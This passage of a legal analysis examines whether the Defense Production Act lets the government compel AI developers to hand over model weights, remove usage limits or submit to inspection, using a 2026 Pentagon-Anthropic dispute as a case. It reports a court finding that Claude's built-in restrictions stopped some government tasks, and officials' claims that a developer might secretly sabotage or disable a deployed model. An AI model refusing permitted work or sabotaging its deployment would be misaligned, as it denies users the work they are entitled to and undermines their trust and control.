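A developer would mainly object that handing over weights is not "allocation", which means dividing a supply among people who want it. When the government allocated copper in 1951, copper that went to a shell factory was no longer available to a radiator maker. The Navy can receive a copy of a weights file without leaving anyone else with less of it. Commerce defines allocation as control of "distribution", and its rules permit an allocation order only when priority ratings cannot secure enough supply for national defense, or when using them would cause severe and prolonged disruption of the civilian economy. Neither condition describes a file that the developer could copy overnight but does not want to.

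Mehra argues that AI is not in short supply, citing more than $214 billion in AI market revenue in the year after President Biden's 2023 order on AI. She was writing about that order's reporting requirements, and the figure is weak evidence about the supply of weights, because a single company may hold the weights of a particular model even when the market for AI products is large. The government could argue that copies of the weights are scarce because the developer limits them. It could add that section 101(a) does not mention scarcity, and that Commerce imposed the restriction in its rules on itself.

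That reply has some force, but it requires an odd reading of "allocate" as "order the owner to give us one", which would cover nearly any compelled transfer of property. In the rules, the word seems to have a narrower meaning. Before acting, Commerce must prepare a plan that lists the sources of supply, the quantities or percentages for each purpose, and the expected effect on civilian buyers. The order must also have a start date and an end date. An official could set an end date for a copy of the weights, but by then the recipient may have studied them for months.

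The phrase "upon such conditions" lets the president attach conditions when he allocates something he already has power to allocate, but it does not enlarge the list of things he can allocate. He might, for instance, allocate a share of a developer's service to the Navy and try to set aside the developer's usage restrictions as a condition. An order to deliver the weights, however, would demand a separate asset rather than attach a condition to the service.

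The government could try to obtain the weights through an allocation of services. Suppose the president allocates a developer's AI service to the Navy on condition that the model run on a classified network with no outside connection. The developer cannot answer queries on that network from its own data center, so it must install the weights inside the network. The government could then argue that it had allocated only a service and specified where the developer must perform it. It could cite the "directive" in Commerce's rules, an allocation order that can divert services and facilities from one purpose to another.

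This is probably the best argument for moving weights under Title I, but it would justify only limited access to them. The developer's staff could install and run the model, and the order could forbid the Navy to examine, alter or copy the files. If officials wanted to open the files or train the model further, they would be claiming rights in the weights that the service does not require.

### The requisition power Congress let lapse

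The developer has a better argument from the Act's history than from any of its definitions. Congress listed two separate purposes in the opening words of the 1950 statute: to establish "a system of priorities and allocations for materials and facilities" and to "authorize the requisitioning thereof". Title I covered priorities and allocations, while Title II, "Authority to requisition and condemn", covered taking property.

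Under Title II, the president could requisition equipment, supplies, materials or facilities, or just their use. He first had to determine that the defense need was immediate and allowed no delay or resort to another source, and that he had exhausted other means of obtaining the property on fair terms. The government had to pay just compensation. An owner who rejected the president's figure received three-quarters of it promptly and could sue for more. Congress added authority to condemn real property on July 31, 1951, but ended the whole title at the close of June 30, 1953. It formally repealed the title in 2009, in section 2(a)(2) of Public Law 111-67.

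Titles I and II make sense together only if Title I did not permit requisition. Title II required the president to prove an immediate need and exhaust the alternatives before taking property. If Title I had already allowed him to take whatever property he considered useful for national defense, Title II would have been pointless, because he could have called the same seizure an allocation and skipped both steps. President Truman did not use Title II when he seized the steel mills in 1952, although it was still in force.

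The lapse of Title II adds a little to this argument. Congress kept Title I in force and let Title II expire, and a court should hesitate to restore through Title I a power that Congress let lapse. But the end of a temporary wartime power may show only that the war was ending, and the armistice in Korea came within a month. The 2009 repeal carries even less weight, because it removed a title that had been out of force for 56 years. The most important point is that the two powers coexisted in 1950, when Congress wrote the central wording of Title I alongside Title II.

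The government can reasonably answer that companies routinely transfer property under Title I. When a steel mill fills a rated order, the government acquires steel that the mill might have preferred to sell elsewhere. The existence of Title II therefore cannot mean that Title I never requires a company to give up its goods, and statutes often overlap.

The line more plausibly runs between what a company produces for sale and what it keeps in order to produce, since it cannot run between services and property. The government can use a rated order to obtain steel, but taking the rolling mill would have required Title II. Weights are closer to the rolling mill, because the developer uses them to generate the output it sells and may have much less to sell without exclusive control of them. A developer that licenses copies of its weights has made them partly a product for sale, which is another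 reason its past dealings matter.

The analogy is weaker if the government takes a copy of the weights rather than exclusive possession, because the developer can keep using them, while a mill owner who loses the mill cannot keep rolling steel. The government could argue that a paid order for a copy resembles a compulsory license, which leaves the owner in business. But Title II also covered taking only the use of property, under the same conditions and with the same duty to pay. Congress thus treated even some temporary and partial takings as requisitions, and Title I has no comparable procedure for setting compensation.

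### The major questions doctrine and the 2026 tariff ruling

Under the major questions doctrine, officials who claim an extraordinary power of great economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it, and a plausible reading of broad statutory language is not enough. The Supreme Court stated the rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned carbon emissions from power plants. Courts consider the breadth of the claimed power, its consequences, and whether anyone has claimed it before.

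Lawyers now usually cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) as well. President Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the president "regulate" importation in an emergency. On February 20, 2026, the Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "There is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (quoted in Reason's *The Supreme Court Just Struck Down Trump's 'Emergency' Tariffs*, 2026). He noted that no earlier president had read the statute to authorize tariffs.

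A developer would want to cite the sentence because the DPA is also partly an emergency statute, but the sentence is not binding. According to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), the Court ruled 6–3 that the wording of IEEPA does not permit tariffs. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts in relying on the major questions doctrine, and the law firm Dorsey & Whitney describes that part of the opinion as non-precedential. Rozenshtein, writing five days after the ruling, said that the Court had used the doctrine to strike down the tariffs, which overstates the doctrine's role because only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it.

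The part of the Court's opinion that binds lower courts may be more useful to a developer. The Court reasoned that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax, which Congress grants separately, and that Congress would have delegated the tariff power "clearly and with careful constraints" if it had meant to. The Court's order taking the case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025), lists "direct and compel", "nullify" and "prohibit" among IEEPA's powers. That long list of strong powers did not imply another of a different kind. A developer could likewise argue that Title I's power to "allocate" does not imply a power to "requisition", which Congress granted by name in Title II, with careful constraints.

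The government would reply that Congress passed the DPA specifically so that presidents could direct private industry, and wrote "require acceptance and performance" into section 101. Officials used the Act to allocate the nation's steel in 1951, so a court could hardly call economic compulsion under it a surprise. An order for one company's model weights is also much narrower than tariffs on nearly every trading partner. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025) concludes that the major questions doctrine would require new legislation before agencies could run an approval system for AI models. That conclusion concerns a standing regime for an industry and does not automatically apply to a single military purchase.

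Mehra argues that courts are more willing to find a broad delegation when the subject overlaps with the president's own constitutional powers, such as foreign affairs. She cites the 2018 decision upholding Trump's entry restrictions, where the Court did not raise the doctrine. This argument could help the government, because supplying the armed forces is close to those constitutional powers. But the order would apply to an American company's property inside the United States, and the president lost the tariff case despite his foreign affairs arguments.

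Rozenshtein seems right that a demand becomes harder to defend under the major questions doctrine the further it moves from priority access to an existing product. In a passage quoted in Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rules Trump cannot impose tariffs using emergency powers law*, Gorsuch would require the president to identify "clear statutory authority for the extraordinary delegated power he claims". The government has clear authority to put its orders first, but no equally clear authority to acquire the asset behind a company's whole business. If Title I gave it that power over weights, the same reading would cover a drug company's cell lines or a chipmaker's designs. A court that disliked the major questions doctrine could reach the same result by comparing Title I with Title II.

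### How well Title I supports each kind of transfer

Title I gives some support to an order for a copy of a model's weights, but how much depends on the developer and on what the government may do with the copy. The government's case is strongest against a company that has recently sold copies of the same model's weights, because that company cannot easily claim that it does not supply them. An order to install a model on a classified network while the developer keeps control of the files is harder to support, but it could be defended as a condition on a service. The government's case is weakest when it orders an unrestricted copy from a company that has only ever sold access. Commerce would have to override the exception for items not supplied, and the government would then have to persuade a court that "acceptance" of an order extends to an asset the company keeps for its own use. The government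 would probably lose, although the breadth of section 101(a) makes that less certain.

An order giving the government exclusive possession of the weights is much harder to support. An order to deliver a copy can pass for a purchase, but a sale doesn't normally require the seller to delete its own copies, so the government would also need a directive. Commerce's rules let a directive prohibit the use of selected materials, but they also say that allocation must not make any person "relinquish a disproportionate share of the civilian market". A developer that lost its only copy of its main model would relinquish its entire share. Cutting off every commercial customer of a leading model might also count as controlling general distribution in the civilian market, which would require the scarcity findings in section 101(b). Even with those findings, the government would be doing what Title II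 once authorized, but without the findings of immediate need or the payment procedure that Congress had required.

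## The Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA against Anthropic unless it dropped two restrictions on the use of its Claude models. He did not ask for the models' weights. When Anthropic refused, he declared it a supply-chain risk instead of issuing an order under the Act, and the lawsuits that followed are about that designation. The threat still helps to explain the limits of Title I, because it raised the possibility that the government might demand unrestricted use or retraining of a model without demanding its weights. The court filings also describe who controls a model once it runs on a military network, which affects how much the government would gain by taking the weights.

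### From the 2025 contracts to the designation

Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy was looser for military customers than for commercial ones. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person stepping in.

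The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

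Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each refusal. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule them out. The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not constrain the military beyond what the law requires. The disagreement was partly about future uses, since the Congressional Research Service noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

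Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors, or he might use the DPA to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

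At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to ban contractors' private dealings.

Both men allowed up to six months to phase Claude out, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period. Ordering Anthropic to keep serving a customer that had just banned it looks a little like compelled performance under Title I. But neither man named a statute that would support such an order, and Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

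Nobody reported a demand that Anthropic surrender its model weights, though some of the officials' language could be mistaken for one. Hegseth wrote that his department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models", and according to the trade publication MeriTalk, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche also spoke of "full access" in April. But Hegseth specified lawful defense purposes in the same sentence, and the contract negotiations were about what the military could do with Claude.

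### Claude without its usage restrictions

To get what Hegseth wanted from a DPA order, the government would have had to show that Claude without the two restrictions is the product Anthropic already sells, so that the order would change only the terms of a sale. If it were a new product, the government would have had only the weaker argument that Title I lets it make a company supply something it does not normally sell.

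The government would point out that deleting the two clauses would leave the model's weights unchanged. The evidence in the California case supports this, since the restrictions on military users are purely contractual and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic had also negotiated over its terms for months and given up most of them, which makes it harder to describe any particular clause as part of the product.

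Anthropic would answer that it sells a service with limits and has never offered the military a version without these two. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave, including how they fail. On this view, the limits are like the load rating on a crane. A construction firm that orders the same crane without the rating gets the same steel, but it is asking the manufacturer to supply the crane for lifts the manufacturer considers unsafe. The comparison fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance, because much of Anthropic's objection to surveillance concerned what a capable model would let the government do.

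The government has the stronger argument on whether the product is the same, but Anthropic could still have grounds to reject a rated order, at least until Commerce intervened. A buyer normally has to meet the seller's regularly established terms, and restrictions that appeared in every version of Anthropic's military policy are a good example of such terms.

An allocation order would avoid that ground for rejection, because the president can attach conditions to it. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government, but he quoted Charlie Bullock, who has also analyzed how the DPA applies to AI, as saying that neither side has "a slam dunk".

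But Hegseth's statements would have made an allocation order awkward to defend. Under Commerce's rules, allocation is mainly a remedy for shortages. The Pentagon was not short of AI services, and Hegseth had just told Anthropic that other vendors were available on his terms. The government could have replied that Claude was better than the alternatives, but it would still have had to explain why it was departing from its own rules to win a dispute over contract language.

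### Retraining and the Apple cases

Deleting the clauses might not have given the Pentagon everything it wanted, because the refusals trained into Claude would remain. To be sure that Claude would comply, the government might have to order Anthropic to train those refusals out.

A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Anthropic gave evidence in the California case that it cannot update Claude like conventional software but must train a new model to replace the old one, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it. Anthropic could therefore invoke Commerce's exception for items a company does not supply.

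The government would have two replies. First, Rozenshtein notes that officials could describe retraining as the development of a "critical technology item", which would make it a service under the DPA, though a developer could dispute that a model counts as such an item. Second, Anthropic already makes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users that refuse less than its commercial models, so the government could say that adapting models for official customers is part of the company's ordinary work and that it is asking for one more adaptation. This is a reasonable argument for small changes, but Anthropic had never offered a model adapted for the two uses it prohibited.

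An order also could not guarantee a useful result. Training can remove a model's refusals fairly easily, but if Amodei was right about reliability, the model Anthropic delivered could still identify targets inaccurately. The president must find that a company is "capable" of performing an order before he imposes it, and Anthropic could argue that no company was yet capable of performing this one.

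Rozenshtein considers the closest precedent to be the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to compel Apple to help unlock iPhones. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help open a phone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Apple would have had to write a version of its operating system that let the FBI try passcodes without delays and without the phone erasing its data. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. It objected to the order, but the government got into the phone another way and dropped the case in March, so no court ruled on the objections.

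In the other well-known case, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to order Apple to help access a phone, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The phone ran older software that Apple already knew how to bypass. The ruling therefore supports Apple's general objection to being forced to help, but it did not decide whether a court can make a company write new code.

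In both Apple cases, the government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue orders to support their existing jurisdiction. The DPA grants a power to compel production, which the All Writs Act does not, so the government's legal footing against Anthropic would be firmer, as Rozenshtein says. But a retraining order would demand more in other respects. The California order would have limited Apple's software to a single phone, while the Pentagon could use a retrained Claude for any number of operations. Both orders would require engineers to undo a protection they deliberately built, and a judge might want clearer statutory language before approving that. The Apple cases produced no appellate decision, so they are weak authority for either side.

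### Who controls Claude on a classified network

The government may already have part of what it would gain from a transfer of weights. When Claude runs on a closed military network, its weights must be on machines inside that network, as OpenAI's o3 weights are at Los Alamos. The filings in Anthropic's case describe a broader practice, though they refer to "models" and do not discuss the weights separately.

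Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic's only role in deployment is to provide the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. After that, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model, and it cannot see what users type. Claude Gov has a monitoring program that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot block anything. The model does not change by itself, and if Anthropic trains a better version, the Pentagon decides when to install it.

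These facts undercut the Pentagon's original explanation for the designation. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a March 2 memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a court declaration on March 17. A week later he filed another that discussed only the danger of future updates, and the government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the department's true concern.

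Because the model was already on its network, the Pentagon could probably have used Claude for a prohibited purpose without Anthropic finding out. A DPA order for unrestricted use would mainly have given the Pentagon the permission it lacked.

Hosting a model still falls well short of owning a copy. Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, but the Pentagon may be unable to alter it too, because the license may forbid that and a contractor or cloud company may control the machines and the encryption keys. A forced transfer of a copy could remove those obstacles. It would add little to the military's existing ability to keep Claude running, but an agency that reaches a model only through the developer's API would gain that ability as well.

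### Two courts and two procurement statutes

Anthropic filed two suits on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Congress had assigned review of actions under one of them to a particular court. Neither court had a DPA order to review.

The California case concerned Trump's directive, Hegseth's public announcement and a formal designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252. Congress wrote that section to keep compromised technology out of national security systems, and it defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert those systems. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it notice and a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that a supplier that openly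 insists on contract terms is not a saboteur under the statute. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his powers. Under her ruling, the Pentagon can still buy its AI elsewhere.

Judge Lin cited the threat to invoke the DPA as evidence of the officials' motives. In her view, Hegseth could not have made the threat if he sincerely believed that Anthropic would poison its software. She did not decide whether Title I would have authorized an order for unrestricted use.

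The second suit challenged an exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a fairly limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage military purchasing during a conflict. The California injunction remained in force, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that the April decision had undone it. Judge Lin noted in August that agencies had been complying with her order for more than five months. GSA, the agency that runs much of the government's civilian purchasing, had restored Anthropic's products to its systems after the March ruling. Anthropic could therefore sell to civilian agencies but not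 to the Pentagon.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for finding a security risk. He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. The court found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision. It also rejected the free speech claim, because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

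Some of the disagreement between the courts comes from the statutes. Section 4713 covers a risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. A supplier that trains its model to refuse certain work fits that wording more easily. The California case also included a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which are harder to explain as precautions. But the courts also disagreed about the motive, which the difference in wording does not explain.

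The September ruling may not be final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary for key points when the legislative history describes different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

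If the ruling stands, the Pentagon will need the DPA less in disputes like this one. It can make a refusal expensive by excluding the supplier, without proving that any statute lets it compel the sale. But exclusion does not get the Pentagon the product, and it pressures only companies that want the military's business.

### Was Anthropic both a risk and indispensable?

The Pentagon had reason to worry about depending on Anthropic. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) criticizes the designation but accepts that a vendor that can restrict uses during an operation creates "a single point of failure". Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned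 Claude's use in a military operation. Commanders cannot be sure that the supplier interprets the contract as they do, and they may not have time to ask.

Anthropic disputed much of this. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the operation, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. The best-documented refusals came when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The company also said its two contractual restrictions had never affected a government mission. That claim is compatible with the D.C. Circuit's finding that Claude had refused some official tasks, because the court was describing restrictions built into the model, though the difference matters little to a user whose work has stopped.

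Critics considered the Pentagon's position incoherent. Endrias and Rozenshtein wrote that the government could not call Claude both too vital to accept any limits on it and too dangerous for any agency to use. Judge Lin made a similar point, reasoning that invoking the DPA would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security.

The charge is partly unfair. Title I does not require a supplier to be indispensable, and the Pentagon routinely places rated orders for ordinary goods. The talk of designating Anthropic as essential came from Hegseth. A product can also be valuable while its supplier's terms are a danger. An army might badly want a particular truck engine and still refuse to rely on a manufacturer that reserves a say over where the trucks may go. It could try to remove the condition by law or stop buying the engine, and both responses would address the same problem. Hegseth's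 two threats make sense on that reading, and so does the D.C. Circuit's view that Anthropic lost its place because it refused a contract term.

The reading fails once the government says that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its models. A company willing to sabotage its models would be at least as dangerous under a DPA order, which would force it to keep supplying a customer it resented. In the California case, government lawyers argued that the risk existed regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. Judge Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the terms. Officials also did not behave as if they feared sabotage. They planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Within weeks, the White House was discussing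 joint work on Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

Trump's February 27 statement about Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it", would also make any later DPA order against the company harder to justify. Under section 101(a) as now worded, officials could still call such an order "appropriate". If Congress deletes that word, as H.R. 7688 proposes, they would have to defend the order as necessary.

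## Demands for information and inspection

Section 705 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. 4555) separately authorizes the president to demand information and inspect property, so officials may not need to buy anything to learn what a model can do or whether its developer is obeying an order. Section 705 is a stronger basis for inspecting model weights than Title I is for transferring them, but it probably does not let the government keep a working copy for its own purposes.

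### What officials can demand under section 705

The U.S. Code section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* allows the president to obtain information from any person, require reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect "the books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of that person. He can do so by regulation, subpoena "or otherwise". A company can be subject to these demands even if it has no government contract and is not suspected of breaking the law.

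The main limit on a demand is its purpose, which must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. If a developer told the Navy that it had no computing capacity left for a rated order, officials could demand its usage records and visit its data center to check. Since 2003 the section has also expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department conducts these studies through mandatory surveys of companies. In 2011, for example, it required telecommunications companies to report on foreign-made equipment in their networks.

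The president must also issue regulations that require someone with authority to first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and require officials to make sure that no federal agency already has adequate and authoritative data. A developer whose model the National Security Agency (NSA) has already tested could use the second requirement to resist further tests for the same purpose.

If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order the company to testify or produce documents, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willful disobedience is also a crime, with the same maximum penalties as a violation of Title I. The government can also seek an injunction under section 706.

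It is unclear how long these powers would survive a lapse of the Act. Section 705 lets the president keep using them for two years after the Act lapses, but the Act's termination clause ends section 705 along with most of the rest of the Act. H.R. 7688 would postpone the problem to 2031. In either case, section 706 lets the government continue a lawsuit over something a company did before the lapse.

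### Whether weights are information, records or property

Model weights fit some of the terms in section 705 better than others. "Books, records, and other writings" are mostly documents in which a business keeps track of what it has done, such as a training log. The weights are a product the company made and uses to answer customers' queries. The government could argue that the weights file is a record of the result of training, but by that reasoning a finished engine would also count as a record of its assembly.

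"Property" is a more natural description of weights, at least if the law treats them as property at all, but "information" also fits. The choice matters because Congress let the president "obtain" information but only "inspect" property. The government therefore has a textual argument for demanding the file itself if weights are information, but if they are property, the section lets officials examine the file but not take it.

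The government would point out that agencies routinely obtain chemical formulas and source code by subpoena, and that secrecy alone does not excuse a company from producing them. The developer would answer that investigators can learn from reading a formula but can learn almost nothing from reading weights, and that a copy of the weights is valuable mainly because it can do work. On that view, a government that demands the weights as information would mainly be obtaining a working tool.

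The developer seems to have the slightly stronger argument. Weights are both information and a working asset, and a judge might ask what officials intend to do with them instead of deciding which category applies.

### Keeping and running a copy

An inspector has to run a model to learn much about it, just as a safety inspector may have to switch on a machine. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld an agency's aerial photography of a chemical plant, holding that an agency with investigative authority does not need explicit permission from Congress for each technique. Federal testers could cite that decision to justify running a model on the developer's computers, giving it test questions and recording its internal activity. They would have more trouble demanding that the developer's engineers build new tools for them, because section 705 covers testimony and reports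 but not labor.

Officials would have the best case for inspecting the weights themselves in a dispute over a rated order. Suppose the Navy pays for the same model that a bank uses but suspects that it is getting a weaker one. Officials could reasonably want to compare the two weight files. They could do this without taking either file by watching the developer compute a hash of each. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. The words "or appropriate" mean that officials need not always choose the least intrusive method, but a demand for a copy would be weaker when such an easy alternative exists.

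Section 705(b) complicates the developer's position because it shows that Congress expected officials to leave with copies of some documents. It lets a company keep its original records at its usual place of business if it gives the government a certified copy, or if the two sides formally agree on what the records contain. This spares a manufacturer from sending its ledgers to Washington, but it would do little for an AI developer, which cares much more about who has a copy of its weights than about where the original is kept.

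The government may use a copy of model weights obtained for an inquiry only for that inquiry. If the Navy obtained weights to check compliance with an order and then used them to analyze intercepted messages, it would no longer be enforcing or administering the Act. Government lawyers might argue that this analysis promotes national defense, which is the Act's purpose, but pursuing a statute's general aim is different from administering it. By their reasoning, an inspector who borrowed a machine tool could keep it to make shells.

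A developer would also worry about who else might receive the copy. Section 705(d) forbids officials to publish or disclose information that a company asks them to keep confidential, on pain of a fine or prison. The president can lift the restriction if he decides that secrecy is contrary to the interest of the national defense. It is also unclear whether giving the weights to another agency counts as disclosure. From 1953 until 1992, a separate paragraph expressly barred agencies, in most cases, from sharing with each other information that the Korean War price control office had collected. Congress never extended that wording to the rest of the information obtained under the section, so the government could argue that the general rule forbids only disclosure outside the government.

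### The 2023 order on AI reporting

The government's one large attempt to use these powers on AI developers did not ask for weights. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and section 4.2 directed Commerce to require reports under the DPA from companies developing the most capable models. Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report:

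- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity. The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to collect reports. In September, Commerce proposed a rule to make them quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

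Critics argued that the reporting requirement exceeded the Act. Mehra objected that the DPA concerns tangible supplies. A better argument starts from the purpose clause in section 705. Biden was not placing rated orders for AI or allocating it, so the reports did not obviously help administer any program under the Act. He seemed to be supervising the safety of a commercial technology, and critics thought that Congress would have to authorize this directly. They could add that Congress would have had little reason to add industry studies in 2003 if the general wording already let officials collect whatever they found useful about an industry.

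The Biden administration's defenders could rely on that same addition. AI is part of the industrial base, and the armed forces use it. Officials cannot judge how far to depend on AI companies without knowing which ones can train advanced models or protect them from theft. The power to "require such reports" also suggests that Congress did not limit officials to a single survey. Companies had to report, but they did not need permission to train or release models.

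The reply is convincing for a survey of who has advanced models, how much computing power they use and whether their weights are secure. It is less convincing for recurring reports on every safety test, some of which had little to do with defense production. No court ruled on either before the revocation. Another president could make the same demands while section 705 remains in force, and would face the same objections.

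Biden's order is only modest evidence about demands for the weights. His officials may have thought the Act did not authorize such demands, or they may not have wanted custody of files that foreign spies would try to steal.

### Fourth Amendment limits

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, protects companies as well as people, but it gives them fairly weak protection against subpoenas for business records. Under *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946) and *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a court will normally enforce an agency's subpoena if Congress authorized the inquiry, the demand is reasonably specific and the material is relevant. The agency does not need a warrant or any evidence of wrongdoing.

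A subpoena for weights would be very specific, and the developer could easily copy the file. The main dispute would be over relevance. Officials who wanted to know how well a model writes malware could get test results, or run their own tests, without the file. A judge might therefore narrow the subpoena, or enforce it only if the file stayed on the developer's premises. But the developer would need the judge to examine these alternatives closely, and judges usually defer to agencies on relevance.

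The company has a right to ask a judge to review the demand before it complies. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court held that an owner must have a chance to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it is penalized for refusing. A developer could use this review to contest the demand before anyone outside the company sees the weights.

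Entering the developer's offices is a larger intrusion. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspectors, the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to inspect a business that refuses entry. This warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case, because officials may only have to show that they chose the business under a reasonable, neutral plan. Commerce's rules for rated orders likewise let an inspector who is turned away apply for an inspection warrant, and the judge may consider the application without hearing from the company.

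Closely regulated industries, where owners expect inspectors, are an exception. In *Patel* the Court said it had recognized only four: liquor, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. AI development lacks the long history of close supervision that most of those industries had. A licensing law with regular inspections might eventually bring it within the exception, so developers that rely on the Fourth Amendment now might not be able to in ten years.

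It is also unclear whether copying the weights counts as a seizure. A seizure normally interferes with someone's possession of property, but a developer still has the weights after the government copies them. In *United States v. Gorshkov* (2001), a federal trial court in Seattle held that FBI agents had not seized data by copying it from computers in Russia. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that copying is a seizure because it ends the owner's exclusive control. Kerr's view makes more sense for weights, which are worth so much because few people have them, but the Supreme Court has not settled the point. If copying were ruled a seizure, the government would have to act reasonably. Whether it would also have to pay is a separate issue under the Takings Clause.

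### Access by agreement under Executive Order 14409

The current administration has mostly obtained access to AI models by asking. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to early reviews of their models by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let a Commerce agency examine major new models before and after release.

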